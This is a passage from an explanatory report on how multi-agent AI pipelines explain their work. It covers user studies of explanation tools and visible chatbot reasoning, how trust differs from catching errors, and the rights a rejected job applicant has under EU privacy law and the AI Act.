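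Participants gave the new tool higher ratings for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, although several still found the outputs too dense. They rated the feedback function lowest, partly because 20 minutes left little time to revise a pipeline and run it again. Several valued the automatic judge for pointing them to the agent at fault, and some pasted its reasons into the agents' instructions. One called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own".

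*XAgen* reports that the tool helped people find failures more efficiently, but the study did not record times or count correct repairs. Its evidence is ratings and comments from colleagues, who may have been generous. Participants' willingness to copy the judge's reasons may mean that they found the reasons useful, but it may also mean that they trusted the judge too much, since the study did not measure how often the judge was right.

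Eight people are enough to reveal that a function is confusing, and a unanimous preference among them would be unlikely to arise by chance, but they are too few to estimate rates precisely. A problem that affects 30 percent of users has about a 6 percent chance of affecting none of the eight. Suppose the researchers had counted successes, and two people had found the faulty agent only with the new tool while the other six did equally well with both. If the tools were equally good, both of those results would still favour the new one by chance a quarter of the time. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary and plan to measure time and accuracy, and to remove one function at a time to see which ones help.

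### Three explanations for different moments

*Less Interaction But More Explanation* matches its three types of explanation to different moments in a run. For the quarterly report, they would cover the following.

| Type | What it covers | Best time | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and process | The steps, the tools, and which agent did what | Before the run, and again afterwards | "The fetching model requests the latest closed quarter" |
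| Uncertainty | Assumptions, weak sources and likely errors | During or after the run | "September's books may not be closed" |
| Coordination | How agents divide the work and settle disagreements | Before the run if possible | "The checking model does not see the accounts" |

The most distinctive part of the proposal is its explanation of how the agents coordinate. It responds to two mental shortcuts that communication researchers have described. People may believe a result because several agents agreed on it (the consensus heuristic) or because a specialist agent handled each step (the authority heuristic). The finance director could take both shortcuts when she reads that a "checking model" approved the draft. Telling her in one sentence that this model never saw the accounts would remove the reason for her confidence.

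The proposal doesn't call for giving all three explanations at once, because too much information can undermine oversight. Users also need a way to respond. The paper criticises ChatGPT's agent mode for showing more steps than anyone can review and for letting users respond only by pausing the agent or taking over the browser.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. Most of He and colleagues' participants preferred to inspect a plan first, which fits the paper's advice to explain plans in advance, but their preference does not show that doing so improves results. The paper also proposes letting users choose which explanations they see, which carries a risk. The finance director might switch off the explanation of coordination because it never changes, and a colleague who takes over her job would then never see it.

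### Visible reasoning and unwarranted trust

Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) measured how such text affects readers, which is a separate question from whether it matches what the model did. Each of the 234 participants told a chatbot about a habit to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. One group saw a five-second statement in which the chatbot stressed its reliance on expert knowledge. Another saw a statement about empathy, and a third saw no thinking.

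A language model wrote these statements, following instructions about their tone. The instructions for generating the advice were the same for all three groups, but the group that saw the statement about expertise rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 in the group that saw no statement. The statement about empathy made the chatbot seem warmer but did not clearly raise this score.

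Part of the effect may come from the five-second pause, which only the groups that saw thinking had. Some participants took it as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. The scale also contains three questions about understanding and only one about trust. Cox and colleagues did not test whether people followed bad advice more often, so their result concerns trust, not reliance (what people do with an answer). They cite a study of loan decisions in which conversational explanations raised understanding and trust but also made people rely too much on the AI's recommendations.

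Longer reasoning text doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites evidence that wordy reasoning can make users perform worse and judge their own performance poorly. The organisers of a workshop on misleading explanations, listed among ACM IUI's *Workshops* for 2026, state that explanations may increase unwarranted trust even when designers intend no harm. They call such unintended effects "pitfalls" and use "dark patterns" for deliberate ones, such as an explanation added only to make a product seem trustworthy.

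Some added trust is justified. If a pipeline's reports are nearly always right and the finance director distrusts them all, an explanation that raises her trust is an improvement. The experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues are more worrying than a higher rating for a chatbot, because people in them were also confident about work that was known to be wrong.

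### Satisfaction, trust and errors caught

The studies measured different things, and only some of them put errors in front of people to see who would notice.

| Study | Effort or satisfaction | Trust or confidence | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (13 people) | Some advanced tools took less effort | Rose during the session | Plans slightly worse with advanced tools |
| Anthropic's testers (1,053) | Not reported | Not reported | 13.6% of dangerous commands |
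| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study (12) | Errors found faster | Higher when people missed an error | No clear change |
| Dissanayake and colleagues (36) | Not compared here | Often high despite missed defects | Visible failures caught, silent defects often missed |
| *XAgen* (8) | Higher ratings | Not reported | Not measured |
| Cox and colleagues (234) | No clear change in wish to use it again | Higher with a statement about expertise | Not measured |

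For oversight, the last column matters most. Satisfaction and trust can't replace it, because in several of these studies people felt confident or worked faster without catching more problems. Satisfaction still matters in practice, since people switch off requests that annoy them and then miss later alerts.

Researchers also have to include correct work and count false alarms, because the number of errors caught is not enough by itself. If two of 20 reports are wrong, a finance director who holds back all 20 catches both errors but delays 18 good reports. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection together with the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and whether the situation recovers. The participants who noticed the estimated aquarium price but never found the real one would do well on detection and badly on recovery.

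The furniture company would learn little about its oversight from four real reports a year. It could occasionally put an old balance sheet into a practice report and record whether the finance director stops the report, how long she takes, and whether she then gets the right balance sheet.

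## What is a person affected by a pipeline's decision entitled to be told?

The timber supplier who relied on the autumn report when he gave credit has no right to an explanation under the two European laws on automated decisions discussed below, because the pipeline made no decision about him. He would have to use other rules, such as company or contract law. A rejected job applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation.

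Suppose the furniture company is hiring a production planner and five models handle the 80 applications. The table follows one of them.

| Model | Supplier | What it did with the application |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model | A recruitment software firm | Recorded 2 years' experience, although the CV shows 12 |
| Research model | The same firm | Summarised what the applicant's former employers do |
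| Scoring model | A second firm | Gave her 54 points out of 100 |
| Ranking model | The furniture company | Put the ten highest scores on a list, without her |
| Writing model | A large AI company | Wrote "Other candidates had more relevant experience" |

The personnel manager interviews the ten people on the list and never sees the other 70 applications. The applicant wonders who could have had so much more than 12 years' experience, and asks why the company didn't interview her.

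### What job seekers thought of a system that explains

Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Let's Get You Hired*, built a system to give job seekers the feedback that employers rarely provide. One agent plays a critical recruiter, another plays an encouraging mentor, and a third, the moderator, combines their answers. Four job seekers helped design the system. Another 20 then uploaded a CV and a description of a job they wanted, received a matching score with reasons, and questioned the system during interviews of about 45 minutes.

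Before using the system, participants rated their past experiences of hiring by recruiters or screening software. Afterwards they rated the system on the same scales. The system scored 34 percent higher for actionability, 30 percent higher for trust and 40 percent higher for fairness. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen rating of the system would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of past hiring at least 90 percent of the time.

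However, participants were comparing a helpful tool with their memories of real rejections. Bhattacharya and Verbert acknowledge that those memories may be biased. The system also explained only its own score, which was the average of the recruiter agent's and the mentor agent's scores. No employer took part, so it never explained an actual hiring decision, and nobody checked whether people with higher scores got more interviews.

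The reasons participants gave for their trust don't fill that gap. Eighteen of the 20 trusted the system because it showed how their profile matched the job, and its assessment often agreed with their own. But a system that merely repeated people's opinions of themselves would also agree with them. One participant asked whether a two-year career break after childbirth would reduce a woman's chances, and the system gave no biased answers to such questions. However, a model can answer that question without bias and still give lower scores to CVs with a break. To check for this, researchers would have to get the system to score many pairs of CVs that differ only in the break.

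In longer conversations, the system sometimes lost skills or job requirements that its agents had extracted correctly. Several participants said they would correct such mistakes with follow-up questions, which they could do because they were able to question the system about their own CVs. The applicant to the furniture company has only the letter, so she can't know that the reading model recorded 2 years instead of 12.

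### What European privacy law already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital, which guides how courts read the law, gives the example of "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

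The law makes exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that another law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person involve a human, give her view and contest the decision. The furniture company had only 80 applications, so it might struggle to show that automatic rejection was necessary. If it couldn't, the rejection could be unlawful however well the company explained it.

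Article 15 entitles people to their own data and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that suggested very good credit. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

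The judgment settles several points:

- The woman has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, including which data the agency used.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system is no excuse for not explaining it.
- The agency has to explain why the score it disclosed differs from the assessment that led to the refusal, if the Austrian court confirms that they differ.
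- A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in all such cases.

The CJEU also suggested that, for a credit profile like this one, it might be enough to tell the woman how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the formula, her value for every factor, and a year of other scores for comparison. The CJEU did not require all this. She may therefore be entitled to a faithful explanation but unable to check for herself that she has received one.

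An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), deals with scores that one company produces and another uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. So a company can't avoid the rules just by leaving the last step to someone else.

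### Did the 2026 amendment postpone Article 86?

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* sets these conditions:

- The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, took a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, other than under point 2 of that list.
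- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No lawful exception applies, and no other EU law already gives her the same right.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the affected person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers employment, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes a real part.

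The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Union gave late technical standards and unfinished national supervision as reasons. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and did not change the starting date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. That date was 2 August 2026, according to the original timetable published with the text in the European Union's *Article 86*, so the article formally already applies.

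Whether anyone can use this right yet depends on how the Act is interpreted, and there are two obstacles. First, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027. Second, the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date, including any such hiring system in use today, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole regulation, not just Chapter III, except for the ban on prohibited practices.

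A court could read the exemption more narrowly, since explaining a decision doesn't require redesigning a system. Lawmakers also left Article 86 off the list of postponed provisions. The obstacles still seem stronger than these arguments, so an applicant rejected now would do better to rely on the GDPR.

| Rule | What the applicant can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to data | Her data, including the score | Applies |
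| GDPR, automated decisions | An explanation, and usually a human review | Applies if the decision was solely automated |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but probably unusable for now |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Nothing directly, but they require records and human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

Proposals to amend the GDPR were still being negotiated when the amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

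Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. One question is whether a phone customer may learn which algorithm calculated her bills (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). Another is whether a court may demand the source code. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, expected neither case to succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". He wrote in May, before Article 86's starting date and the amendment.

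### Which of the five outputs is the decision?

How these rules apply to the furniture company is interpretation, because neither *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* nor *SCHUFA* concerned a pipeline of language models.

"The decision" most naturally means the refusal to invite the applicant, since that is what affected her. An explanation would then have to cover whatever determined the refusal: the 2 years recorded by the reading model, the 54 points, and the rule that only the ten highest scores go on the list. It should include the research model's summary only if the summary changed the score. The writing model, which wrote the only explanation she received, had no influence on the outcome.

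A lawyer could instead treat each output as a separate decision. The applicant would then get five explanations, each accurate about one model, but together they would hardly be concise and intelligible. She would have to work out for herself how a misread date lost her the interview.

*SCHUFA* does support treating the score separately in some cases. If the scoring firm assesses people on its own account and sells the results, the applicant could probably demand an explanation from that firm too. The argument is weaker if the firm only supplies software that the furniture company runs on its own applicants.

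If the personnel manager approves the list without opening the other applications, the ranking in effect determines the outcome, and a court would probably treat the rejection as solely automated. If the manager reads the applicant's CV, sees the 12 years and rejects her for another reason, the decision is not solely automated. The applicant could still ask for her data and have the wrong figure corrected. But until Article 86 becomes usable, neither law clearly entitles her to an explanation of how the score influenced the manager.

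### Who has to explain when the models come from different suppliers?

The applicant asks the controller for an explanation under the GDPR and the deployer under the AI Act. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. In this example, the furniture company is both controller and deployer. It must answer for the decision, so it owes her an explanation even though the reading model made the mistake.

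The company may not have the information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. It concludes that the roles to which the law assigns duties, such as provider and deployer, do not fit neatly onto a workflow built from many firms' components. The person supervising an agent may see only the final output, and another firm may control the logs. This is expert opinion and does not measure how often the problem occurs, but it describes the furniture company's position well.

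The AI Act partly addresses this problem. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools or services to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. The requirement exempts firms that publish free, open-source tools, but not those that publish general-purpose models. If the furniture company combined the five models into a hiring system itself, it is probably the provider as well as the deployer, and could demand such an agreement.

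Another rule applies when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then give that company documentation, describe known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly prohibited high-risk use of the system. A large AI company could add such a prohibition to its terms and have no duty to the furniture company under this rule. Breaches of both rules are punishable by fines, but the rules belong to the postponed part of the Act.

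Until December 2027, the furniture company therefore depends on its contracts. Before buying, it could require each supplier to store the input, output and model version for every application, and to allow reruns. If the scoring firm kept no record, a court will have nothing to examine under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets. The company is also unlikely to have a defence if its supplier refuses to explain, since the complexity of a system isn't a defence either.

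Because these records contain personal data, Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access by role and keeping routine data for less time than evidence a regulator may need.

### Would a generated narrative satisfy the law?

A short narrative in plain language suits the form the CJEU requires better than a full execution trace does. The provisions discussed here don't forbid a language model from writing it. The difficulty is that the narrative must explain what the company "actually applied", which is close to what researchers mean by a faithful explanation. The credit agency's account of "equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it didn't explain why the woman had been refused.

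The furniture company's letter has the same fault. "Other candidates had more relevant experience" is plausible, but it doesn't tell the applicant which facts about her the company used. A better version would be: "Our software recorded two years' experience from your CV and gave you 54 points. Everyone we invited scored at least 71. With 12 years recorded, you would have scored about 78." She could reply the same day that the two-year figure is wrong.

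The last sentence of that version follows the CJEU's suggestion about different data, but it is harder to write for a language model than for a formula, because the model might give the same CV 48 points in one run and 74 in another. The company would have to rerun the application many times with the correct figure and report the range of scores. If the unchanged CV also sometimes scored above 71, the company would have to disclose that chance played a part in the rejection for its explanation to be truthful. No court has yet said how much variation a company must disclose.

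Another open question is whether a human check can replace an explanation. According to the case tracker EU Law Radar, a court in case C-245/25, the other reference about Article 86, asks whether it is enough that an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience. The article's wording suggests not, because saying that an expert checked the result leaves out the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC campaigned for the right, but its view matches how the CJEU reads the GDPR.

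Jenkins and colleagues add that explanations alone do not amount to compliance and must also connect to concrete duties, rights and powers to intervene. At the furniture company, somebody would need the authority to change the 2 to 12, rerun the application and offer the applicant an interview while the job is still open.
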